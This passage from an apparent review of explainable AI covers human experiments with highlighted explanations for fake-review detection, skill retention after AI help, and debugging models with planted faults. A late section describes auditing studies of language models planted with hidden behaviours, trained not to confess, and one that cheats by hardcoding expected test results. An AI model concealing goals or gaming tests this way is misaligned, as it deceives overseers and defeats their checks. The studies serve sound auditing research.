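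The reliance figures are somewhat more encouraging. People who saw the prediction with signed highlights followed right predictions 16.4 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment, the gap was only 5.3 points for people who saw the prediction with an unsigned heatmap. For a model that is right 86.3% of the time, the larger gap adds about 3.9 points to people's accuracy and the smaller one about 1.2. The tutorial may have helped people notice the model's mistakes, but the second colour may have helped too, and the experiments had different participants.

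The best group's overall accuracy was 74.0%, slightly below the 74.6% scored in the 2019 experiment by people who saw the prediction and its stated accuracy without a tutorial. Lai, Liu and Tan conclude that tutorials are mainly useful because they let people do well with signed highlights alone, which leaves people more control over the decision. Experiment 2 could not test this because everyone in it had taken a tutorial.

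### Experiment 3: LIME, attention and a linear model

Experiment 3 compared three kinds of highlights, each with and without a tutorial of spaced-repetition examples. Some participants saw words with large SVM weights, and others saw words that LIME or attention scores identified as important to BERT. All participants saw highlights, but not the model's prediction, while judging the new reviews.

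| Highlights | Accuracy without a tutorial | Accuracy after a tutorial | Gain | Found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights (signed) | 64.1% | 72.8% | 8.7 points | 85.0% |
| LIME for BERT (signed) | 59.2% | 64.9% | 5.7 points | 57.5% |
| BERT attention (unsigned) | 54.1% | 58.2% | 4.1 points | 47.5% |

People made better judgements with SVM highlights than with LIME highlights, and better judgements with LIME highlights than with attention highlights. These differences and the overall benefit of the tutorials were all significant (p < 0.001). Tutorials also made people faster. People with SVM highlights took 6.1 minutes to judge the 20 reviews after a tutorial and 9.7 minutes without one, although the tutorial itself took longer than the time they saved.

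BERT was more accurate than the SVM, but its explanations helped people less. Lai, Liu and Tan had predicted this, partly because the same important words recur more often in SVM explanations. Someone who learns from an SVM that "Chicago" counts towards a "deceptive" label can also apply this to every review that contains the word, but a word's LIME coefficient can change from one review to the next.

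Attention highlights seem to have helped people very little. Untrained people scored 54.1% with highlights, compared with 54.6% without them in Experiment 1. People who had highlights and took a tutorial scored 58.2%, close to the 57.9% scored in Experiment 1 by people who took a spaced-repetition tutorial and had no highlights at the test. These comparisons are approximate because the experiments ran separately and the tutorial in Experiment 1 explained the SVM.

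The results do not show that LIME was better than attention for teaching. Among people who had no tutorial, LIME led by 5.1 points. The tutorial increased that lead to 6.7 points, but this 1.6-point increase is well below the change of about seven points that an experiment of this size can reliably detect. Most of LIME's advantage therefore came from people seeing its highlights while deciding, which is decision support.

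People may also have learned to read the display more than to recognise fake reviews. The spaced-repetition tutorial for the SVM improved accuracy by 8.7 points when highlights stayed on screen, but by 3.3 points when people worked without them in Experiment 1. The difference between these gains is again too small to be certain.

### Did LIME win because of its colours?

Lai, Liu and Tan showed LIME words in green and red but attention words only in shades of blue, because attention scores have no signs. They had predicted that LIME would do better for this reason and interpreted the result as further evidence for signed highlights.

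Experiment 2 suggests that colour could account for all of LIME's lead over attention. Accuracy was 12.9 points higher with signed SVM highlights than with unsigned ones, while LIME's lead after a tutorial was 6.7 points. If signs helped as much with BERT as with the SVM, people would have scored about six points higher with attention than with LIME in the same display, which would mean that attention chose the more helpful words.

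That calculation is not good evidence for attention. Signs may help people less with BERT, since LIME only estimates them. In Experiment 2, the people who judged reviews with unsigned highlights had trained with red and green ones, and the switch may have confused them. But the effect of the display is large enough that Experiment 3 cannot show which method highlighted better words.

Signed highlights may also have helped because their colours nearly reveal the model's prediction. This would fit Experiment 2, where adding the prediction to signed highlights raised accuracy by only a non-significant 1.6 points. If people mostly read the prediction from the colours, signed highlights would leave them less control over the decision than Lai, Liu and Tan suggest.

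*Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a related problem. An explanation calculated for a particular class can make that class appear more likely than it is, because it obscures evidence for the other classes. This should be less of a problem for Lai, Liu and Tan's display, which shows words for both classes, but the balance of colours still hints at the answer.

Participants evidently did not just copy BERT's predicted label. Anyone who could read that label from the LIME highlights and always followed it would have been right about 90.9% of the time, but people achieved only 64.9% after a tutorial. The existing data could show how much the colours influenced them. If people were following a prediction they had inferred from the colours, those with signed highlights should have misjudged more of the reviews that the model got wrong than those with no help did.

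### Which extra conditions would separate the causes?

A fair test would show LIME words and attention words, each with and without signs. Experiment 3 tested only LIME words with signs and attention words without them. The other comparisons below would address the remaining uncertainties.

| Question | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| Does LIME choose more helpful words than attention? | LIME words and attention words, both in one colour |
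| How much do signs help? | The same LIME words in one colour and in two |
| Would attention do as well if it had signs? | Attention words and LIME words, both in two colours |
| Do signs help mainly by revealing the prediction? | Signed highlights, the prediction alone, and random words coloured to suggest the prediction |
| Did people do worse with LIME than with SVM highlights because of LIME or because of BERT? | LIME applied to the SVM, and the SVM's own weights |
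| Do explanations teach more than practice does? | The same ten reviews and answers, with and without highlights |
| Which method leaves people with more skill? | Tutorials with each method, followed by a test without highlights |

Attention scores have only one sign, so they can't show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. Multiplying them by gradients is one way to add that direction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) tested whether explanations get the direction right. Raw attention was among the worst methods, while versions that used gradients largely avoided the problem. But gradients can also change which words have the highest scores. A cleaner test would keep the ten words that attention selected and use another method only to colour them by direction.

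All groups should also study the same ten reviews. In Experiment 3, the reviews depended on the model and the explanation method, so people with LIME tutorials practised on different examples from people with attention tutorials.

The missing combinations of words and colours are unsigned LIME and signed attention. Testing each with and without a tutorial would take four groups of 80 people and cost about $1,000 at the original experiments' rate of pay. It would be safer to repeat the original LIME and attention conditions at the same time.

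### Do signs still help after the explanation is gone?

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison, using tabular data. It showed people the same explanations with or without signs, then tested them both with the explanations on screen and without them. The task was forward simulation, in which the 335 participants predicted a model's output from five attributes. In each of two sessions, they practised on ten cases with feedback before the tests. One group never saw explanations.

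| Data and explanation method | Signed, on screen | Unsigned, on screen | Signed, removed | Unsigned, removed | Never shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type, SHAP | 94.7% | 61.7% | 56.6% | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| Wine quality, LIME | 83.8% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 61.3% |
| Income, LIME | 85.8% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 73.7% | 68.4% |

While explanations were on screen, people who saw signs were significantly more accurate than people who didn't on two of the three datasets. After the explanations disappeared, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. For forest type, the advantage of signs fell from 33 points to slightly below zero.

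Interviews with 20 students before the main experiment suggest why. Everyone who saw signed scores learned to add up the evidence for each side or just look at the longest bars. This works very well for predicting the model's output, because the scores nearly give the answer, but it teaches people little about how the attributes determine it. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted models of people's reasoning to the results, only 32% to 65% of participants who had trained with signed scores still seemed to add up evidence once the scores were removed.

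Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that training with explanations led to lasting learning, but their pairwise tests offer only limited support for this. Of the six groups tested without explanations, only the one that had trained with unsigned explanations of wine quality did significantly better than people who had never seen any explanations.

Unlike in Lai, Liu and Tan's experiment, participants here predicted the model's output instead of the correct answer, and the unsigned version left out evidence against the prediction. The experiment still shows that one display can help people much more than another while they are looking at it, without teaching them any better.

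Errors in an explanation may also prevent learning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI system's decisions over 20 training cases with feedback. Each group saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, and only the group with fully correct explanations rose above chance during training. Methods such as LIME only approximate a model, so they could be a weak basis for teaching. However, the experiment tested whether people understood the system, not whether they learned to do its task.

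### Teaching reasons instead of words

The students in Lai, Liu and Tan's interviews wanted to know why a word was suspicious. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers possible reasons. Qu, Guo and Wang trained a simple classifier on the same Chicago reviews and found 30 words that were consistently useful for detecting fakes. They then prompted four language models for patterns that might explain why. For "Chicago", "hotel" and "millennium", the suggested pattern was that fake reviews often use general terms and the names of well-known places or brands.

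In a study with 220 crowd workers, people who learned such patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without help than people who had seen only the words. The study is more direct evidence about human training than Experiment 3 because it measured what people could do on their own. It tested the content of the explanation, not the method that selected the words.

The evidence does not settle whether general rules teach better than examples. In Experiment 1, written guidelines worked about as well as random examples with highlights, and combining the two worked no better. Qu and colleagues' patterns may have helped because they explained particular words that people could look for, but the comparison with bare words cannot confirm this.

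A language model can also generate a convincing reason unrelated to the data. Qu and colleagues checked for this by giving the language models the patterns and asking them to classify the reviews. Accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points. This check is weak because the patterns came from words that the researchers had selected using the same reviews.

A harder test used 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier trained on the words in the Chicago reviews was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for one that used only the patterns and 77.9% for one that used both. The patterns therefore added useful information in other cities but did not replace the words. A person who has learned that fake reviews mention the city could apply that idea outside Chicago.

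Qu and colleagues interviewed eight people, and all of them were confused by highlighted words without reasons, much like the students in 2020. When they saw the patterns, seven of the eight accepted some and rejected others based on their own ideas about fake reviews. That may protect people from bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject a real pattern that seems wrong.

Even good patterns may not stay useful for long. Crowd workers wrote the fake hotel reviews in this dataset more than a decade ago, and someone who has learned how people invent a hotel stay may gain little when a language model writes the review. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that neither people nor language models could distinguish fake product reviews written by a language model from real ones.

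### Teaching people when to trust a model

A tutorial can teach people about the model's weaknesses instead of about the task. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) tried to teach people which questions an AI system answers well and which they should answer themselves. They object that selecting examples with LIME ignores what the person already knows. An example is most useful if it changes a decision the person would otherwise get wrong.

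Their method assumes that people decide whether to trust the system by remembering similar examples, and fall back on their earlier habits if they remember none. Each teaching example $z$ has a surrounding region, with a boundary $\gamma$, in which its lesson applies. Starting with no examples, the algorithm repeatedly adds the example and region that most reduce the expected loss $L$ from wrong answers:

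$$(z,\gamma)=\arg\min_{z,\gamma}\,L\bigl(D_t\cup\{(z,\gamma)\}\bigr)$$

where $D_t$ is the set chosen so far. The method can also require that the same decision, to trust the system or not, is best for every case in a region. Mozannar and colleagues proved that with this requirement the algorithm achieves at least 63% of the reduction in loss that the best possible set of the same size would achieve.

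They tested the method on crowd workers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia with help from a simulated AI system. For each teaching example, a worker went through four steps:

1. Answer the question.
2. See the correct answer and the system's answer.
3. Read a description of similar questions, with two contrasting examples that mark the limits of the lesson.
4. Write down a rule for when to rely on the system.

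About half the workers correctly identified where the system tended to fail, and their performance improved. But these workers may have been more able or attentive to begin with, so their results don't reliably show how much the teaching helped. Mozannar and colleagues also gave the system weak areas that people could recognise, because the real model they examined had few clear ones. The weaknesses of a model like that would probably be harder to learn.

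Lai, Liu and Tan selected only examples that the model got right, so their tutorials could not teach this lesson. They suggest that future tutorials show a model's limitations as well as its strengths.

### Do people keep their skills after AI help?

Researchers who study people working with AI seldom look at learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. More recent experiments have tested people after removing an AI system's help. Most provided answers or advice rather than explanations of a classifier, but they show that measuring skill while help is available can be misleading.

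In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 185 people had AI help with 12 problems and a control group of 120 worked alone. The people with help solved more of these problems, but on three further problems without help, they solved fewer and skipped more than the control group. However, more people seem to have dropped out of the control group, which may have left it with stronger participants and exaggerated the difference.

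*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a game scored by the number of discs a player holds, out of 64. Players with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it. In later rounds without help, the assisted group had no reliable advantage but still rated their own success more highly. Players who did better with help tended to do worse alone (correlation −0.31).

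People who used AI for logic puzzles also did worse once it was no longer available. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), they solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked for help. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to ask.

The effect of AI help on later unaided performance depends on the kind of help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Unrestricted help improved their results during practice but lowered their later results without AI, while a tutor designed to guide their learning largely avoided this harm. A 2024 study by Karny and colleagues found that people did better with help, but it detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting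 benefit afterwards.

Explanations may teach more when they leave the decision to the person. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) found that people made better decisions and learned when an AI system gave an explanation without a recommendation. Adding explanations to recommendations did not seem enough to make people think carefully about them. This is a reason to teach with highlights and no prediction, the display Experiment 3 used during its test. But if signed colours reveal the answer, they could remove the need to think, so people might learn less from the display that helps them most during a decision.

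Lai, Liu and Tan tested participants only minutes after the tutorial, so their study doesn't show how long any learning lasts. Because they chose spaced repetition partly to aid long-term memory, a second test some weeks later, without highlights, would be a fairer trial of the method.

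## Which explanations help people find faults in a model?

Explanations help people find a fault when it shows up as words or image areas that an ordinary person recognises as a bad reason for a prediction. They help much less when few texts show the fault, or when nobody knows what kind of fault to look for. In tests without people, LIME and a simple gradient score picked out planted cue words well in BERT, but the ranking of methods was different on another type of model. Investigators studying language models with hidden behaviours have gained most from tools that try many varied prompts or compare a model with an earlier version of itself.

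### Four ways to test debugging

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, distinguish four experimental set-ups.

| Set-up | What people do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the fault | Study one faulty model's predictions and explanations | They name the bad reason and do not trust the model |
| Choose a model | Compare two models with similar test accuracy, one of them faulty | They choose the sound one |
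| Repair the model | Mark the features it should not use | The model is more accurate after the change |
| Find corrupted data | Look for altered training examples | They find many, and correcting these improves the model |

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they tested whether it helped people spot a model's faults, choose between models and repair them. To test spotting, they deliberately trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then called any animal in snow a wolf. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME explanations of the same ten images, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

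That is a large change, but no comparison group took a second look without explanations. The students also saw only a faulty model, so the experiment could not measure how often explanations make people suspect a sound one.

To study the choice between models, Ribeiro and colleagues used their newsgroup classifier again. Its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about Christianity and atheism. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the first version, which did worse on the web pages.

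Mechanical Turk workers compared the two classifiers' explanations of a few posts, with 100 workers in each condition. Most chose the better classifier, and they did so more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes influential words until the prediction changes. They also did better when SP-LIME selected the posts than when the posts were random.

In the repair experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without them. Ten workers did the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five new workers continued from each classifier produced in the round before, which resulted in 250 final classifiers. A round covered ten explanations of ten words each and took 3.6 minutes on average. The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, although the workers knew nothing about machine learning and never saw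 those pages. Choosing examples with SP-LIME again worked better than choosing them at random. Both groups of workers saw LIME explanations, so this experiment does not show that LIME is better than another method for repair.

Finding corrupted training data calls for a different kind of explanation. Highlighted words explain a prediction by its input, so they do not point directly to a bad training example. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. Idahl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples and used influence functions to look for the flipped examples.

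### How to plant a fault

Experimenters often plant a fault in a model by adding a decoy, a spurious cue that the model will learn, to its training data. One earlier experiment on film-review sentences inserted the word "text" at a random place in positive sentences and "video" in negative ones, producing sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". Idahl and colleagues object that people can spot such a decoy just by reading the data, which defeats the purpose of testing explanations.

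They made a more natural decoy by deleting every negative sentence that contained "movie". The remaining sentences were all genuine and grammatical, but "movie" appeared only in positive ones. A BERT model trained on these data learned to associate the word with positive sentiment.

Two measures describe how strong a decoy is. Let $X$ be the dataset, $X^d$ the texts that contain decoy $d$, and $y_i$ the label of text $i$. Productivity $p_d$ is the share of the affected texts that carry their most common label, and coverage $c_d$ is the share of all texts affected:

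$$p_d=\frac{\max_{c}\,\bigl|\{i\in X^d : y_i=c\}\bigr|}{|X^d|},\qquad c_d=\frac{|X^d|}{|X|}$$

The same measures apply to natural faults. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup data, for example, has a coverage of 0.22 and a productivity of 0.99. The "movie" decoy has a productivity of 1 but a coverage below 0.033.

A model may not learn a decoy if the real task has an easier or more reliable rule. A model that ignores word order cannot learn a decoy that depends on it. Experimenters therefore have to check whether the model learned the decoy, by comparing its performance on the original data with that of a model trained without the decoy. On unaltered test sentences containing "movie", the BERT model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

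Accuracy has to be measured separately on the affected texts. If the model would otherwise have been right on 93% of them, a fall to 47.5% lowers accuracy on the whole test set by at most 1.5 percentage points. If the test data have the same bias as the training data, accuracy may not fall at all, because a model that relies on the bias still gives the right answers.

### Finding a text that shows the fault

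A developer can notice the "movie" fault only in an explanation of a text that contains the word. Many experiments show participants nothing but affected texts, which Idahl and colleagues criticise because developers cannot select such texts without already knowing the fault. If a developer reads $n$ randomly chosen explanations, the probability that at least one shows the fault is

$$P(n)=1-(1-c_d)^n$$

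At 3.3% coverage, a set of ten explanations has only about a 28% chance of including an affected text. A reader would need about 90 explanations for a 95% chance of seeing one. Reading that many would take roughly half an hour at the pace of the workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' repair experiment.

Seeing the fault once may not be enough, because "movie" highlighted in a single positive review looks harmless. The developer needs about 140 explanations to be 95% sure of seeing the fault at least twice. These figures assume that the explanation method highlights the word every time.

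Developers can search more efficiently than this, but each shortcut has a weakness. SP-LIME gives priority to words that matter in many texts, so developers may see a rare cue late. Some researchers explain only the model's wrong predictions, which misses a cue that leads to right answers on the available data. A program could also list words that occur almost entirely in one class. The list would include "movie" without any need for explanations, but it would also include many rare words that the model may not use.

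Another option is to explain the whole model at once. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes FIND (Lertvittayakumjorn et al., 2020), a debugging method that summarises each feature a neural text classifier has learned as a word cloud. People judge which features are irrelevant, and the developer switches those off and retrains the model on the rest.

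With FIND, people don't have to search for a text that shows the fault, but a summary can hide a small fault. FIND worked better on conspicuous faults, such as gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than on subtle ones. One subtle fault arose when a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of one type of product classified reviews of another.

### Which methods highlight the planted words?

Once a developer has an affected text, the explanation still has to mark the right words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this on film-review sentences, longer film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data and used them to plant three kinds of shortcut:

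- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the class, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the class.

For each shortcut, they added altered texts to the training data, making the dataset 20% larger. They then verified the shortcut by testing models on texts whose labels followed it. Models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the labels.

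Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. They counted the top word for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the other shortcuts. The table averages their published results over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, average | 0.42 | 0.35 |
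| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zeros | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from a mask or unknown-word token | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

LIME is the only method that did well on both models. The L2 norm of the gradient was nearly perfect on BERT but poor on the LSTM, while gradient times input showed the opposite pattern. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer, make its gradients less noisy.

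Small differences in settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its L2 norm cut precision on BERT by more than half. This may explain why an earlier study, which used averages, found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time. LIME did better when it replaced words with an unknown-word token than when it deleted them. For long texts, it needed more than 100 altered copies of the input.

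A method that worked on a simple shortcut could do worse on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts, but its precision on long film reviews fell to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second token as context. On Wikipedia comments, LIME's precision on BERT fell from 1.00 for the single-token shortcut to 0.59 for the one that needed context.

These tests were easier than a real search for faults. The shortcut affected about one in six training texts, roughly five times as many as the "movie" decoy did, and appeared in every test text. Bastings and colleagues ran each test on a single trained model and did not include attention scores. They also did not study people, and they doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

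The L2 norm found the most shortcuts in BERT. Its highlights are unsigned, so they show how much a word influenced the prediction but not which label it supported. This limitation matters less to someone looking for a suspicious word than to someone judging a hotel review.

### Do people notice what the highlights show?

Even an explanation that marks the fault correctly may not persuade people to reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it classified pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. All 15 attribution methods they tried, including LIME and a version of SHAP, gave weight to the background.

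They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and highlighted areas, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The highlights came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. These are the median ratings for three of the models.

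| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People who saw integrated gradients gave the sound model and the background-reliant model the same median rating. With the other two methods, participants rated the background-reliant model lower, but some still recommended it. Most participants noticed that the highlights were not where they expected, but they did not firmly reject the model.

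Participants firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. They rejected a model whose top layer had lost its training, and one that received unfamiliar breeds, for the same reason. People most needed an explanation for the background fault, because the predictions alone could look fine. Everyone saw highlights, so the experiment does not show how people would have rated the models without them. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people may rely less on predicted labels in a task they know nothing about.

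The highlights would not have helped much in finding wrongly labelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in the bird-and-dog data and compared the highlights for each mislabelled image with those from a model trained on the correct label. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

Explanations help much more when people know what fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, found that feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation failed when the user did not know the planted cue in advance. They did especially badly on cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also wrongly suggested that a sound model relied on an accidental cue, which could lead a developer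 to remove something useful.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to score all types of explanation on this ability. A high score would show that an explanation carries information about the fault, but a developer would still have to notice that information.

### From finding a fault to repairing it

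In 2019, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared explanation methods by asking people to pick the better of two classifiers. They later found 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to repair a language-processing model. Thirteen included text classification, five used the same collection of newsgroup posts as Ribeiro and colleagues, and only two repaired large pretrained models such as BERT. In four studies, a program supplied the feedback instead of people.

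They consider fake reviews unsuitable for such studies because laypeople are generally bad at recognising them, which would rule out the hotel reviews.

Developers can use feedback to adjust a model's weights directly, correct its training data, or change how it trains, for instance by penalising reliance on words that people have rejected. One study raised or lowered a word's weight by 20% whenever a user said that the word supported a class. No study had compared the three approaches to find out which suits which task or model.

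People also give some kinds of feedback better than others. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite evidence that people concentrate on the few features that most contradict their expectations and ignore the rest. People are also poor at correcting numerical weights, which favours displays where they only accept or reject a word. In an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing people all of a model's internal workings made them worse at detecting its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in.

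Corrections that each improve one prediction may together make the model worse, so developers need to check overall performance after each round of corrections. That check requires data without the fault, such as the separate web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues collected.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Recent experiments plant a behaviour, such as flattering users, in a language model that writes free text, then test whether an investigator can discover it. Few of the investigators are people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier test in which three of four human teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. Such tests are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again, so *AuditBench* used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator.

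The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained in each behaviour using either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

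An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. That is the baseline for the tools below.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
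| Any one of these three, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% | −0.5 to −1.0 points |
| Records of standard test conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

The most successful tools produce many varied examples of the model's behaviour rather than explaining it. This addresses the same search problem that arose with the "movie" decoy. Someone has to find an output worth explaining before highlighting the words behind it can help.

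Tools that read or change the model's activations, the numbers computed inside it, had mixed results. They included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features with short descriptions, and activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Excluding honesty steering, the other four averaged about 51%. On models with the stronger protection, the five tools did three to four points worse than chat alone.

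Internal tools sometimes helped a lot. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with text completion using generated prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to reach the right answer even when they had useful evidence. One model cheated at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Agents also ignored good tools such as plain text completion, which they never used in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

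Internal tools do much better when the investigator also has the model from before the behaviour was planted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\bigr)$$

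where $h_{i,j}$ is the middle layer's activation at token $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is the number of texts. They translated the average difference into related words, and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate whatever the extra training had taught. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, brought up cooking terms and turned a request for a joke into a recipe.

An agent based on GPT-5 received these results for 33 models and could send five prompts to each pair of versions. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models and got the specific details largely right for 30%. An agent without the results identified the general subject for 39% and got the details largely right for 1%, even with 50 prompts.

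None of these experiments tested LIME or attention scores. They show which kinds of evidence help an AI investigator, and a person might use the same evidence better or worse.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues caution that their own results may depend on marks that a planted fault leaves but a natural one would not. Their models had trained on thousands of texts about one narrow subject, so the subject affected their activations even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

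Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection by planting the same behaviours in different ways. They used three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed the behaviour about equally often, so any remaining difference in detection came mostly from how they had planted the behaviour.

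With activation oracles, an investigator identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on average. The rate was 10.8% when Szablewski and colleagues built the behaviour into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and 16.3% when the model had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make detection harder, contrary to Minder and colleagues' result. Szablewski and colleagues used only small models, with about a billion parameters, but their results show that a tool's success on one set of planted faults may not carry over to another.

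In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that language models already had, rather than planting them, and searched for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had been causing it.

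They then gave AI agents the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Agents given sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or a third tool that describes activations in words did no better than agents that only read the conversation. This held for two models under investigation and for agents from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the third tool's output explicitly included the cause only 0.6% of the time.

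This supports the objection, but the two studies set different tasks. The agents in AuditBench had to form a hypothesis, whereas Karvonen and colleagues supplied one and asked for a prediction, which is a form of forward simulation. The tools might have failed because the behaviours were natural, because the task was different, or both.

Some natural faults are easy to find. Nobody planted the misleading words in the newsgroup posts, and laypeople using LIME recognised them easily. Those words were common, visible in the text and obviously irrelevant to religion. A planted fault can be harder to find if it is rare or if the model has learned to conceal it. Coverage, visibility and the investigator's prior knowledge probably matter more than whether someone planted the fault.

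Planted faults are also still the only practical way to count the faults a tool misses, since nobody has a complete list of a model's natural faults. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults planted by several methods. If a tool fails on all of them, it is unlikely to do better on natural faults. If it finds only the faults planted by one method, it may just be detecting traces of the training that planted them.

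When a developer already suspects a cause, testing it directly may be better than using an explanation method. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations each used 5 to 15 prompt edits and cost about $1 to $2. An explanation could still help by suggesting what to test. But when Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the third tool had suggested a cause, they judged that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour.

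## Does the best method change with the use?

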